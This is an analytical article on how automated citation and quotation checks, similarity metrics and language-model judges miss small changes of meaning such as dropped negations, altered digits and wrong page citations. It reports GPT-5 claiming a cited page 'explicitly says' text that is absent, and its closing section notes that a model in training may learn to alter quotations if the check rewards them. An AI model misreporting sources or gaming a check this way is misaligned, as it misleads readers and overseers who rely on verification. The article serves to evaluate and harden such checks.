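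*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a study of how well language models recall facts, checks whether references are real using SourceVerify, a tool that looks up each reference in several catalogues and compares five fields. The title and identifier each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A matching field scores 1, a field the tool could not confirm scores 0, and a contradicted field scores −1. Missing fields do not count.

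Four people rated 288 references, and the tool agreed with 94.4% of their ratings. It accepted no fake references but missed about 11% of the real ones. This is a good result for detecting invented references, but the total score hides some differences. A reference with a contradicted year and four matching fields scores 0.70, the same as one that has an unconfirmed year and venue but no known errors. A reviewer can tell them apart only by looking at the separate fields, which the tool provides.

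*CiteCheck* (2026), another system for detecting invented citations, can give different kinds of error the same score. A language model compares each citation with the closest real publication and scores it from 0 to 10, and a program turns the score into a label using fixed thresholds. Variations in an author's name and a year that is wrong by one or two both belong at 6 or 7, because the reader can still identify the paper. No pair of thresholds on this scale can therefore send these wrong years to a reviewer without also sending the harmless variations in names.

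### Three thresholds tested on 115 citations

Few developers publish the errors their check makes at different thresholds. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher et al., 2026) reports them for CiteVal, which measures how many of a model's citations are real. CiteVal looks up each citation by title or DOI (a permanent identifier) in CrossRef, a register of scholarly publications, and accepts it if the title is similar enough to a registered one.

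The researchers checked 115 citations by hand and compared thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. Their published scores imply that 34 of the citations were real and 81 invented, and also imply the two error counts at the 95% threshold.

| Threshold | False accepts | False rejects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| 90% | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 95% | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% removed 16 false accepts and added only two false rejects. Raising it again to 95% removed three more false accepts but added three false rejects. The additional false rejects were real papers with small differences in the title, such as a missing subtitle. Abu Ahmad and colleagues chose 90%, though they recommend rechecking the threshold before using CiteVal elsewhere.

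Their choice makes sense if both errors are about equally bad. Someone checking a bibliography before publication would probably prefer 95%, since an author can quickly confirm a real paper that the check rejected but may never notice an invented one that it accepted.

The best threshold also depends on the share of invented citations, which is unusually high here at about 70%. If only 100 of 1,000 citations were invented and the error rates at each threshold stayed the same, the 80% threshold would make about 56 errors, the 90% threshold 89 and the 95% threshold 165. The 80% threshold, which makes the most errors at the current share, would then make the fewest. These figures are rough because the false reject rate at 80% comes from a single citation, but a low share of invented citations favours a more lenient threshold when both kinds of error count equally.

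CiteVal's threshold works as well as it does because an invented title usually differs from every real one by many characters, so it does not have to detect a single changed digit. The researchers left out the year, authors and venue because these often differ for innocent reasons, such as when a preprint is later published in a journal. A citation with the right title and the wrong year therefore passes at all three thresholds.

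### How other systems chose their thresholds

Developers have set thresholds for many tasks. In *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, Thai and Iyyer (2025) gave models a whole novel and a piece of criticism with one quotation removed, and asked them to supply the missing words. In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) measured how accurately small language models quote the passages they receive. Wu and colleagues compared the Latin that models extracted from eighteenth-century books with the correct text, word by word.

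| Source | Rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Thai and Iyyer | 95% similarity to part of the novel, and 90% to the missing quotation | Inspecting outputs at several thresholds |
| Abu Ahmad and colleagues | 90% similarity between titles | Hand-checking 115 citations |
| *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* | Edits up to 15% of the length in words, and never more than ten | Larger limits took much more computing and helped little or not at all |
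| Wu and colleagues | Edits up to 20% of the characters in a word | A rule of thumb for scanned text, and a test of other limits |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 80% similarity for "exact", 50% for "partial" | None given with the code |
| *OpenNovelty* | Confidence above 60% | None given with the formula |

These percentages are not comparable because their formulas and units differ. Thai and Iyyer's thresholds suit the task of checking whether the model chose the right passage, since a wrong word or two would not change the answer. Thai and Iyyer wanted to allow for small typographical differences, such as another style of quotation mark, but normalization would have handled the quotation marks without allowing other changes.

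The label "exact" in Subramanian and colleagues' code is misleading in two ways. A quotation as long as its passage may have a fifth of its characters wrong and still count as exact. A perfect but shorter quotation may fail, because the code compares it with the whole passage using difflib's 2M/T formula, which penalizes a difference in length. A quotation of q characters from a passage of p characters can therefore score at most

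2q ÷ (q + p)

A perfect quotation must be at least two thirds as long as the passage to score 80%. If it is less than a third as long, it scores below 50% and the code labels it "inaccurate", a category meant for misquotations and fabrications. The researchers report that 38.8% of the 1,274 quotations from their model, B1ade-1B, were accurate. That figure must depend heavily on how much of each passage the model quoted, so it is weak evidence of how faithfully the model copied.

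*OpenNovelty*, the system that looks for earlier versions of a paper's ideas, has an even more lenient rule. It looks for pieces of the quotation, each at least 20 characters long, and counts a piece as found if at least 60% of its words match. The confidence score is

0.7 × average match among the pieces found + 0.3 × share of pieces found

The system halves the score if the matching pieces are too far apart in the source. A quotation whose pieces all match at the minimum of 60% scores 0.72 and counts as verified. If the system finds only one piece out of ten, but that piece matches perfectly, the quotation scores 0.73 and also counts as verified, because the first term leaves out the pieces that the system didn't find.

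Wu and colleagues justify their limit most carefully. They tested a range of values and saw the largest gains in their models' scores up to about 20%. Some models' scores kept rising after that, but the researchers stopped there because a higher limit might excuse real mistakes as well as scanning errors. Choosing the limit by score alone would have led to a higher one, since a more tolerant comparison can only find more matches.

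Comparing word by word also prevents a long passage from accumulating a large allowance of edits. Under a 20% limit, a three-letter word like "not" must match exactly, but longer words still have room for serious errors. In English, the rule would accept "billion" for "million", which takes one edit in seven characters, and "hypotension" (low blood pressure) for "hypertension" (high blood pressure), which takes two in twelve. It would reject 2021 for 2024, but Wu and colleagues delete all digits before comparing. That is reasonable for studying Latin prose, but a check on doses would miss any error in the digits.

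Some projects don't use a similarity threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested quotations from clinical guidelines and allowed only a fixed list of differences. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), which looks for biblical allusions in Cormac McCarthy's novels, checks quotations from the King James Bible by searching for four-word fragments. A fragment like "it came to pass" appears in that translation hundreds of times, so finding it shows very little about the rest of a quotation.

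*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports the largest test of zero tolerance, using a database of facts about plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. Of the 5.4 million quotations supporting those facts, 90.12% matched the stored text exactly. The searched text did not include appendices, and the figure rises to 93.49% without the quotations that cite them. Zero tolerance is therefore practical when the source is clean digital text, but about 337,000 of the remaining quotations still failed, which is too many for anyone to read.

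### Partial credit for near misses

Some scoring rules award partial credit instead of accepting or rejecting an answer. The best known is Average Normalized Levenshtein Similarity (ANLS), which *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) introduced for questions about the text in images. A model that finds the right sign but misreads a letter would score zero under exact matching, even though it has mostly answered the question.

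ANLS compares the model's answer with each acceptable answer and keeps the highest Levenshtein similarity. If more than half of the answer is wrong, the answer scores 0, on the assumption that the model has picked the wrong piece of text. The final score is the average over all questions.

| Correct answer | Model's answer | ANLS score |
|---|---|---|
| million | billion | 0.86 |
| 1.5 mg | 15 mg | 0.83 |
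| committee | cornmittee | 0.80 |
| 2024 | 2021 | 0.75 |
| not approved | approved | 0.67 |

The tenfold dose error scores higher than the harmless misspelling. A model that got the last digit of every four-digit year wrong would score 0.75, the same as one that got three quarters of the years exactly right and the rest completely wrong. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), which uses ANLS to test models that read images, warns that a higher score does not necessarily mean that more answers are exactly right.

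Small differences in the formula can also matter for short numbers. If the answer is 15 and the model outputs 12, exactly half of the characters are wrong. The original rule scores this answer 0.5, but the formula in *Keep Images in Sight* scores it 0.

Later versions of ANLS mostly deal with other problems. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023) adapts it to questions that have no answer in the document and scores lists regardless of order. *ANLS* (2024) extends the metric to more complicated kinds of output in a version called ANLS\*. The paper acknowledges that two answers with the same meaning can score badly if their formats differ, and that a completely wrong answer scores no worse than a missing one. Both versions still give partial credit for a wrong digit.

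### Years within 5%

ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, compares numbers by value rather than spelling. It accepts a numeric answer within 5% of the correct one and requires other answers to match exactly. The tolerance makes sense for charts because someone estimating the height of an unlabelled bar will rarely get it exactly right. The rule also catches a lost decimal point, which edit distance counts as a change of only one character.

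A 5% tolerance fails badly on years. Five percent of 2008 is about 100, so the rule accepts any year from 1908 to 2108. *EvoChart* (2024) points out that the rule treats 1995 and 2008 as the same answer. An edit count would do much better with this pair, because all four digits differ, but it would do worse with 2008 and 2009, where only one digit differs.

Many chart benchmarks nevertheless adopted the 5% rule. *ChartAgent* (2025), which lists several of them and follows the same standard, tried other tolerances on its ten best-performing models. Accuracy rose as the tolerance widened, but its own system ranked first at every tolerance. The choice of tolerance may therefore matter little for finding the best system, but it affects how accurate that system appears.

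*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) gives a better reason than custom for its 2% tolerance. In its own test, people estimating values from charts without number labels were consistently within 2% of the true values. That tolerance would still be useless for dates, because 2% of 2008 is about 40 years.

Two other corrections restrict the tolerance to certain answers. *EvoChart* labels each question as strict or flexible. The answer must be exact if the chart prints the value, but the 5% margin applies if the reader has to estimate it. *ChartQAPro* (2025), a harder successor to ChartQA, sorts answers by type. Years must match exactly, other numbers keep the 5% margin, and text gets an ANLS score. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) describes the rule as also requiring exact matches for multiple-choice and true-or-false answers.

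*EvoChart*'s rule is the better model for checking quotations, because it allows an error only where the reader has to estimate. If a chart prints 52% above a bar, *ChartQAPro* would accept 50% and *EvoChart* would not. But *EvoChart*'s rule requires somebody to label every question, whereas a program can recognize most years by itself.

Neither correction has fully replaced the original rule. In November 2026, *Keep Images in Sight* still scored ChartQA with a 5% margin for numeric answers, and the only exception it states is for a correct answer of zero.

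## Do meaning-based metrics notice small changes of meaning?

Edit counts and numeric margins measure how far two texts differ, so they treat a lost "not" as a small change. A meaning-based metric should give a high score to "cornmittee" for "committee" and to a faithful paraphrase, but a low score to "did approve" for "did not approve". Researchers have built several families of these metrics, but most still give high scores to some sentences that contradict their source.

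### How the metrics work

The older metrics count shared words. The best known is ROUGE. One version, ROUGE-2 precision, is the share of a summary's neighbouring word pairs that also occur in the source. If the committee's sentence loses its "not", 10 of its 11 word pairs still occur in the source (only "did approve" is new), so it scores 0.91. "The panel turned the dose down that spring", which may be a faithful paraphrase, shares no word pair with the source and scores 0. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a high ROUGE score guarantees only overlap.

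BERTScore accepts similar words as well as identical ones. A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FinNuE*, a study of BERTScore on financial text, explain the calculation:

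- For each word of one text, find the highest cosine with any word of the other text.
- Average these values over all the words, with extra weight for rare words if desired.

The usual version does this in both directions and combines the results. Suppose, for illustration, that twelve words of the committee's sentence have matches scoring 0.98 in the version without "not", and that the best match for "not" scores 0.60. The average is then (12 × 0.98 + 0.60) ÷ 13, or 0.95, because "not" counts for only a thirteenth of the score even though it reverses the decision.

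BARTScore works differently. It measures how likely a summarization model would be to write the summary, word by word, after reading the source.

Entailment models estimate whether a claim follows from a source. They learn from pairs of sentences that people have labelled, for example as agreeing or contradicting each other. In principle, this makes them well suited to faithfulness checks, since "did approve" contradicts "did not approve". SummaC is a metric that uses an entailment model.

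Question-answering metrics such as QAFactEval have one model write questions about the summary and another answer them from the source. For the question "What dose did the committee not approve?", the summary's answer might be 15 mg and the source's 1.5 mg. The metric then compares these strings, and SQuAD's "exact match" function would treat them as identical because it removes punctuation. The metric can also miss a lost "not". If the question is "What dose did the committee approve?", the model may wrongly answer "1.5 mg" even though the source reports a refusal.

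A language-model judge is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5, that receives the source and the claim with instructions to give a verdict or a score. It needs no special training, and its verdict can depend heavily on the instructions.

### Negation in embeddings

Many systems use a single embedding for a whole sentence. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes their difficulty with negation to how the models learn, which is largely from the words that appear around each word. Reports that a committee approved a dose and reports that it refused one both mention trials, patients and side effects, so a model that learns from this context will place the two sentences close together.

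In one example from *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used nine embedding models to compare "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People had rated the sentence and its paraphrase as almost identical in meaning, at 0.96 out of 1. Eight models placed the negation closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both pairs 0.95.

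That example is worse than average. Among pairs that people rated above 0.8, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time. Among pairs rated from 0.6 to 0.8, which are roughly equivalent but differ in some details, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time. Cao attributes this to the models giving topic and sentence structure priority over negation. That priority is often useful, since someone searching for articles on polar bears and obesity probably wants both sides.

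Small changes of meaning lower the similarity score even less when the sentence is long. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a 44-word sentence about grants under a university program and changes "may be available" to "may very well be available". The changed sentence has a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Negating the original instead gives 0.98.

BERTScore has the same difficulty even though it compares word by word. *SITAR* (2026), a study of errors in speech transcripts, deletes one "not" from each of four short texts about a flight booking or a meeting. The altered texts still get BERTScores between 0.951 and 0.987. In the meeting texts, reversing whether the speaker will attend is the more serious error, but it scores slightly higher than reversing whether they are free for lunch. Word error rate is the same for all four texts, so it does no better.

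Embeddings do contain some information about negation. *ALEE* (2026) tested embedding models on four kinds of small edit in many languages. The models consistently handled negation best and had more trouble with antonyms, general terms in place of specific ones, and swapped roles, such as "The committee overruled the minister" becoming "The minister overruled the committee". No model was perfect on any test set. Further training can help, as can Cao's method of giving more weight to the parts of the embedding that best separate negations from paraphrases.

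### Numbers in embeddings

In Huang and colleagues' example, "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% have a BERTScore of 0.97. Changing 4% to 40% even gives a higher score (0.976) than changing 3.56% to 4% (0.964). One reason is that the model splits 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", which have no close match in the other sentence, while 4 and 40 are single pieces that the model treats as similar.

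Huang and colleagues then altered numbers in thousands of sentences from company filings, news and social media. With random changes, BERTScore gave the version with the number nearest the original a higher score than the version with the farthest one in 92% of cases. With trickier changes, such as an extra decimal place or a shifted date, this fell to 83%. When they compared changes in two unrelated sentences, BERTScore gave the smaller change the higher score only 48% of the time, which is about chance level. This last test is somewhat unfair because it measures changes in absolute terms, so a change from 1 to 2 counts as smaller than one from 1,000 to 1,010. Still, when a number changes, BERTScore often falls too little to flag the change.

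*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 sentence-embedding models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each had two possible answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They did best on numbers like 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. This task is harder than checking a quotation, because it requires recognizing that 20 is more than 15, while a quotation check only requires recognizing that 20 is not 5. Even so, these embeddings would be a poor way to detect a changed year.

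### Ranking pairs and setting a threshold

In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested twelve metrics on pairs of summaries that differed by a single error. They took 200 news articles with their summaries and paid people to introduce one error into a summary with as small an edit as possible, producing 889 pairs of original and altered summaries. The researchers specified the type of error for 693 pairs and let people make any error they liked for the other 196. One person changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million, taking the 250 from a weight in kilograms elsewhere in the article.

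Ma and colleagues measured consistency, the share of pairs in which the altered summary scores lower than its original. They also measured ROC AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful summary scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, even if the two summarize different articles. Guessing would give 50% on both measures.

Suppose a metric gives these scores to summaries of three articles:

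| Article | Faithful summary | Altered summary |
|---|---|---|
| Election | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Storm | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Football | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The faithful summary scores higher than the altered one in every row, so consistency is 100%. ROC AUC compares each faithful summary with all three altered ones. The election summary scores higher than three of them, the storm summary two and the football summary one, for a total of six out of nine, or 67%. No threshold works well. Accepting all three faithful summaries requires a threshold of 0.55 or lower, which also accepts two altered ones. Rejecting all three altered summaries requires a threshold above 0.90, which accepts only one faithful summary.

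Real metrics behaved much like this. The table gives results for the 693 pairs with specified errors.

| Metric | Method | Consistency (%) | ROC AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| QAFactEval | Questions and answers | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| BERTScore | Word embeddings | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| SummaC | Entailment | 68.4 | 55.9 |
| ROUGE-2 | Word overlap | 67.2 | 53.2 |

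BARTScore was the best of the twelve at ranking pairs but only fifth by ROC AUC. Its score presumably depends on many things besides faithfulness, such as unusual names, which a summarization model is less likely to write even when they are correct. These influences are almost the same for both summaries in a pair, so the error determines which one scores lower, but they can easily outweigh the error when summaries of different articles are compared.

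ROC AUC is the more relevant measure because a faithfulness check normally has only one summary to judge, with no corrected version to compare it with. Ma and colleagues suggest calibrating the consistent metrics to separate the scores of faithful and unfaithful summaries. The adjustment would have to differ from one article to another, because rescaling every score with the same formula would leave their order unchanged, and ROC AUC depends only on that order.

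The ROC AUC figures may be somewhat too low. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original news summaries contained errors, and a metric that correctly gave those summaries low scores would get a lower AUC for it. This doesn't affect consistency, since adding an error makes a summary worse whether or not it already had one. The metrics are old, but the difference between ranking a pair and judging a single text applies equally to newer ones.

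### A check that approved everything

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined a working system that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same as the original. The system accepted any rewrite with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it accepted all of them. One changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction about patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96.

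The system also accepted all 15 faithful rewrites. A higher threshold would not reliably separate them from the harmful ones because their scores overlapped. Harmful rewrites scored between 0.83 and almost 1, and faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. Even with the threshold chosen to suit the test data, the average of the system's accuracy on harmful rewrites and its accuracy on faithful ones never exceeded 58%. The system did worst on changes from "must" to "should" and on changed quantities. Its performance on negation was closer to chance.

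Frias attributes this to how people write. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they may change nearly every word when they restate it faithfully. In his examples, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its words with the original, and a full restatement about 6%. A score that mostly reflects wording will therefore be higher for the reversal.

The results were much better when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words. The two strongest of nine embedding configurations reached ROC AUCs of 79% to 90%. This comparison is the more relevant one for quotations, which should always keep nearly all their source's words. A single threshold remains a problem for summaries, which may keep many words or few, because the best cutoffs for close and loose rewrites differed by 0.11 to 0.56.

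An entailment model did not solve the problem either. Its ROC AUC was 83% on one set of rewrites but 53% on another, written in a separate session. Frias's test sets were small, with only ten pairs for each combination of wording and meaning, and one person labelled them. The exact figures could easily change with more data, but 56 misses out of 56 are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Corrections and harmless rewrites

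A good metric should score a summary higher when an error is corrected and about the same when only the style changes. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with summaries in which people had found errors and corrected them with minimal edits. They also had GPT-4 paraphrase, simplify or reword the summaries without changing the facts.

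Scores from QuestEval, a question-answering metric, did not rise meaningfully when people fixed the errors. Scores from SummaC and from two models trained specifically to score summaries, UniEval and AlignScore, changed too much after harmless rewrites. For some metrics, a change of style moved the score more than a correction did, and for most, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised the score considerably.

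Negations that didn't change the meaning caused particular trouble. In one summary, an author "mistakenly believed" that an exam would take place on a certain day. The rewrite said that the author failed to realize the exam was "not on the day they thought", which means the same thing. Rewrites like this often lowered the scores from UniEval and from MiniCheck, another specialized model. These metrics were apparently sensitive to the word "not" but didn't always account for its effect on the meaning of the sentence.

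A language-model judge, GPT-4o mini with a short prompt, gave the best results. It consistently scored the corrected summaries higher, and harmless rewrites changed its scores fairly little. GPT-4 wrote those rewrites and may have introduced new errors in some of them, but Ramprasad and Wallace think this was rare.

The judge had a different weakness. It sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles that contained a deliberately false fact, along with one summary that repeated the falsehood and one that gave the true fact. The summary that repeated the falsehood was faithful to the source, but the judge preferred the other one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake with unaltered articles. The mistake is still rare, but it happens where a faithfulness check is most needed, because models are also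 likely to misreport a source with surprising content.

### What SummExecEdit leaves out

In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) tested more than 20 language models as judges on errors that are harder to detect. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus choose a phrase in a correct summary, replace it with something inconsistent with the source and explain the error. This tends to produce one subtle change, whereas a model that rewrites the whole summary often makes several obvious changes.

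Thorat and colleagues then used GPT-4 Turbo to find edits that changed a date or number or swapped a word for its antonym, and removed them as trivial. The resulting benchmark has 2,121 altered summaries and 2,120 faithful ones. If the filter caught everything it was meant to, none of the summaries has a changed dose or year, so the benchmark cannot be used to measure how well a judge would catch 15 mg in place of 1.5 mg. The researchers assumed that such edits were easy to detect and did not publish separate results for them.

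Since half of the summaries are faithful, the published scores imply both error rates.

| Judge | Altered summaries accepted (%) | Faithful summaries rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.5 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.8 | 79.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall accuracy, at 73.7%, but accepted nearly half of the altered summaries. Llama 3.1 8B caught the most errors only because it rejected almost everything. AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are much smaller than most of these models, were 57.4% and 60.0% accurate overall. All the language models missed the same 60 altered summaries, mostly ones with unsupported details, faulty inferences or slight shifts of meaning.

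### Are changed numbers really trivial?

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested the kind of edit that Thorat and colleagues removed. They took numerical claims from fact-checking websites, each with a set of evidence, and changed the numbers in the true ones. The judges had to decide from the evidence whether each claim was true. The table shows error rates calculated from the published accuracies.

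| Judge | Unaltered true claims rejected (%) | Random digits accepted (%) | Wrong number in words accepted (%) | Added minus sign accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.9 | 10.8 | 13.6 | 66.7 |
| o3 | 24.2 | 11.3 | 15.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3 | 3.3 | 16.4 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.6 | 21.1 | 43.2 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.7 | 8.9 | 31.5 | 37.3 |

The column for random digits covers errors such as 100,000 becoming 423,823. Most of the judges caught around nine in ten of these errors or more, so Thorat and colleagues were partly right. The judges did worse when the wrong number was written out, such as "5,000,000 dollars" becoming "fifty million dollars". They did worst when a percentage such as 4% became -4%, although only 51 claims had this change. A reader might well mistake that minus sign for a stray hyphen too.

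GPT-5 accepted fewer wrong numbers than GPT-4o mini but rejected more true claims, so the newer models were not better in every respect. Some of those rejections may have been reasonable, because the evidence attached to a true claim does not always prove it. But a judge that tends to answer "false" will also appear good at detecting altered numbers, so readers need to consider the columns together.

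Showing the judges a few examples of altered claims had a similar effect. With the examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode accepted 12% of the claims with an added minus sign, down from 41%. It also rejected 37% of the unaltered true claims, up from 28%.

Training may work better than prompting. According to *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a model trained only on ordinary claims got fewer than 13% of claims with altered numbers right. Training on six types of altered number raised this to between 96% and 100% on those same types.

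### The right case and the wrong page

Legal citations can test whether model judges compare a claim with the particular text cited. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations a passage from a court opinion or a lawyer's brief, along with the text it cited, and asked whether that text supported the passage. Verma made some citations wrong by substituting a different case or by changing only the page number, for example from page 105 to page 112 of the same opinion. The model then received the text of the wrong page.

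The models caught at least 93% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was changed, they caught between 37% and 61% of the citations in court opinions and between 52% and 83% in briefs.

One passage quoted a court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cited page 364 of a case about a Trump casino. Verma changed the page number to 371, a page that describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something very similar to the quotation. In about two thirds of its misses, GPT-5 made this kind of claim about text that wasn't there.

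The wrong page usually concerns the same dispute, and often the same statute, so it contains many of the names and terms that a supporting page would. A judge that checks for relevance will therefore find the page relevant. Embeddings that place a sentence next to its negation fail in a similar way, because they also mainly reflect the topic. A substring search would have caught many of the errors that GPT-5 missed. When the passage with the missed error contained a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time.

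Verma then tried stricter instructions. The models already had the text of the cited page, and Verma now told them to check that the page contained any quoted words and supported the specific claim, not just the general topic. The table gives the results for court opinions.

| Judge | Wrong pages caught (%) | Right citations rejected (%) | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt (%) | Right citations rejected, strict prompt (%) |
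|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.5 | 43.7 | 82.6 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 68.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |

With the strict prompt, every model caught more wrong pages but also rejected more correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best trade-off. It caught 15 percentage points more errors while its false rejections rose by one point, though it still missed nearly half of the wrong pages. For GPT-5, detection improved by 14.1 points on passages with direct quotations and 10.5 points on the others, so the gain did not come only from searching for the quoted words.

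The true detection rates are probably a little higher, because some of Verma's labels may be wrong. A different page of the same opinion may happen to support the claim, and three legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with the labels on 88% of the citations from court opinions and 84% of those from briefs.

The judge's access to the source matters more than the wording of the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' test of planted errors in legal briefs, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors from memory and 84.4% when it could search for the cited cases. Even with search, only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free case database it searched. GPT-5 flagged a quarter of the genuine citations missing from that database, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged two thirds.

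### Do stronger judges close the gap?

There is good evidence that newer models make better judges, which gives some support to the objection that many of these metrics and models are out of date and that a strong enough judge will see the difference when it reads both texts. In Verma's test on court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but rejected 34.9% of the correct citations. GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught almost as many wrong pages and rejected only 13.1% of the correct citations. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 did worse on both measures, catching 48.5% of the wrong pages and rejecting 15.6% of the correct citations. A stricter prompt alone did not reduce both kinds of error for any model.

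Other apparent improvements only trade missed errors for false alarms, or the reverse. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a judge that works through a checklist, including a question about whether all numbers, dates and names are exactly as given. One round of revisions that tightened the wording reduced the share of faithful summaries it passed from 78.4% to 54.9%. Anyone who looked only at the errors it caught could mistake this for a better judge. In Liu and colleagues' test, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, had the opposite problem. It was correct on 76.1% of the passages it flagged, a far higher share than GPT-5, but it found only 62.8% of the errors.

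Newer models may well do better. The reply therefore seems right about the direction, but it does not yet justify letting an LLM judge decide alone. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on court opinions, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would flag about 12 of them, along with about 128 correct citations. A person checking every flagged citation would read about 140 to find those 12 errors and would miss the other eight or so.

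## Can someone exploit the tolerance on purpose?

Someone who wants an altered quotation to pass can look for changes that the check tolerates, whereas scanning errors and most model mistakes arise without regard to the check.

Let s be the source passage, q the quotation, sim(q, s) their similarity score and t the threshold. If H(q, s) stands for how much the quotation changes the meaning, the adversary's problem is:

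maximize H(q, s), subject to sim(q, s) ≥ t

Nobody has a formula for deciding which alterations are material, but an adversary only has to recognise a useful one. The designer has the harder job of ensuring that no text scoring at or above the threshold t contains a material alteration. An edit-distance threshold that permits even one substitution can't ensure this for any passage containing a number, because one substitution is enough to change a digit.

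Developers usually set the tolerance by measuring the accidental errors that scanners and models make, so it reflects an average over those errors. If scanning errors fall equally on all 63 characters of the committee's sentence, about one in eight will hit a digit, and some of those will turn the digit into a letter or a symbol, which a reader would notice. An adversary can target a digit with every edit. In a 200-character quotation, a 95% threshold allows ten character edits, and it takes only six to drop "not", turn 1.5 mg into 15 mg and change 2024 to 2021.

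*Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, discusses typos as a way to test fact-checking systems and calls it "unlikely that a single character can unintentionally change the semantics of a sentence". That is reasonable for accidental typos, but it does not cover characters changed on purpose.

An adversary can also try more than once. If a check catches 90% of altered quotations and the attempts are independent, someone who submits ten different alterations has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and an adversary who learns from each rejection should do better. Limiting resubmissions reduces the risk without changing the score.

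### Authors, sources and models

Altered text can come from a dishonest author, a tampered source or a model rewarded for passing the check. A dishonest author controls only the quotation. The stored source is still correct, so strictly comparing its numbers and negations with those in the quotation can expose the change.

Tampering with the source defeats that comparison, as transcription errors do, because an accurate copy of the altered text passes even an exact match. *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* examines two settings in which an attacker plants false content in the collection a fact-checker searches for evidence. The change can be very small. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), researchers had a language model find the fewest replacements needed to make a document support a plausible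 wrong answer of the same type as the right one. A program then made the replacements and left the rest of the document unchanged.

A partial defense is to record a digital fingerprint of each source, a short code computed from its contents, when it enters the archive. Any later edit changes the fingerprint. This method can't detect a document that was already false when it arrived, which only a copy from elsewhere can expose.

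A model in training can learn to exploit the tolerance without intending to deceive. Training makes rewarded behavior more likely, so if an altered quotation earns as much reward as an accurate one, or more, the model may learn to alter quotations.

### The FEVER attacks

Much of the early adversarial work used FEVER, a public dataset of short claims. For each claim, a system must decide whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or does not settle it, and return the sentences that prove the answer.

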